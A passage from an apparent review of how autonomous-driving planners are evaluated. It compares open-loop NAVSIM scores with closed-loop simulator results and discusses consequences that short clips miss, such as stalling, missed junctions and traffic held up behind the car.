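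Training on the planner's own mistakes helped. The researchers trained a lane-keeping model first on recorded driving, then on situations it had reached by itself, with a teacher program showing the way back to the route. In the simulator used for training, its pass rate rose from 19% to 51% and then to 76%. Bakshi and Bose's robots also improved most with labels on the planner's own behaviour.

### What later benchmarks found

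NAVSIM, now the main open-loop benchmark, scores a four-second plan on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort instead of distance from a human path. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.90 over eight planners between published NAVSIM scores and results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in a simulated town. They found no significant correlation for the older distance measure over seven planners. NAVSIM's progress score predicted closed-loop results better (0.83) than its collision score did (0.45), probably because almost all of these planners avoided collisions in the open-loop test.

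NAVSIM is less reliable for choosing between leading planners. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran several of them in the same three simulators as *LaWanle*.

| Planner | NAVSIM | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 36.2 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 13.6 |
| garage | 88.6 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 55.2 |
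| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 49.4 |

The two planners with the lowest NAVSIM scores did best on AlpaSim and Odyssey. Both had trained in AlpaSim, which explains much of their lead there. On Odyssey, one was given points along the recorded route, and the other had trained on logs from many of the same routes. HUGSIM gives a fairer comparison, and even there DrivoR did much worse than garage. The NAVSIM scores of the eight planners in the correlation study spanned ten points, while the scores of the planners here span five, so it isn't surprising that NAVSIM separates them less well.

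Small open-loop improvements may not carry over to closed-loop driving either. Seo and Joa cut Alpamayo's open-loop error by 10% with a fixed setting that halved the influence of its reasoning, but the car passed 254 of 300 closed-loop scenes, up from 252. Removing the reasoning cut the error by 3%, but passes fell to 243. Each scene was run only once, so differences this small could be luck. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) used a scorer trained only on open-loop quality to choose between plans. Success in one closed-loop benchmark rose from 29.4% to 31.1%. In another, the car left the road less often but collided slightly more often. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) also reports a large gap between open-loop and closed-loop results for planners that generate paths by diffusion or flow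 matching, now the most common approach.

Closed-loop scores also need checking. In *Lao Siji*, the original lane-keeping model had the best collision score on HUGSIM, but it often stalled, and a stationary car causes few collisions. HUGSIM also steers some simulated vehicles into the car's path. A replay of the human's drive can't react to these vehicles, and its score drops from 0.88 without them to 0.15 with them. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) questions whether Bench2Drive's comfort limits, which came from expert driving, still measure comfort in its simulation.

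### Consequences beyond the clip

Some of the consequences that a five-second rating leaves out have been easier to measure than others.

| Consequence | What the studies measured |
|---|---|
| Missed turns | Up to 42% of turns for one planner in *LaWanle* |
| Junctions the car never reaches | 16–40% of turns on Odyssey |
| Stalling | Up to 30% of turns for one planner in *LaWanle* |
| Traffic held up behind a stalled car | Not measured in *LaWanle* |
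| Missed green lights and the resulting delay | Suggested by Wang and colleagues as an explanation, but not measured |
| Other drivers' reactions | Simulated with simple rules in nuPlan |

A mistake at one junction can keep a car from reaching later ones. In seven out of ten cases where a car never reached a junction, the benchmark had already ended the drive because the car had left its route, mostly at an earlier junction. A rater who saw only the approach to the later junction could not know this.

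Blocked traffic is harder to study because the simulator has to let cars queue. In AlpaSim, the other cars repeat their recorded movements, so no queue can form. In nuPlan, a replay of the human's own drive scored 94 when the other cars followed their recordings and 80 when they reacted. The difference is a poor measure of how real drivers respond, since Dauner and colleagues found the reacting cars unrealistically passive and the replayed ones too aggressive.

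People inside the car experience many of these consequences directly. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) treats a human takeover as a judgment that the previous six seconds of driving were bad, and treats ordinary driving without a takeover as an example to imitate. This works for a late brake or a drift towards the kerb. But if someone takes over near an exit because the car chose the wrong lane 30 seconds earlier, the lane choice still counts as good driving and only the last six seconds count as bad. A one-minute window would include the lane choice, but also a lot of driving that had nothing wrong with it.
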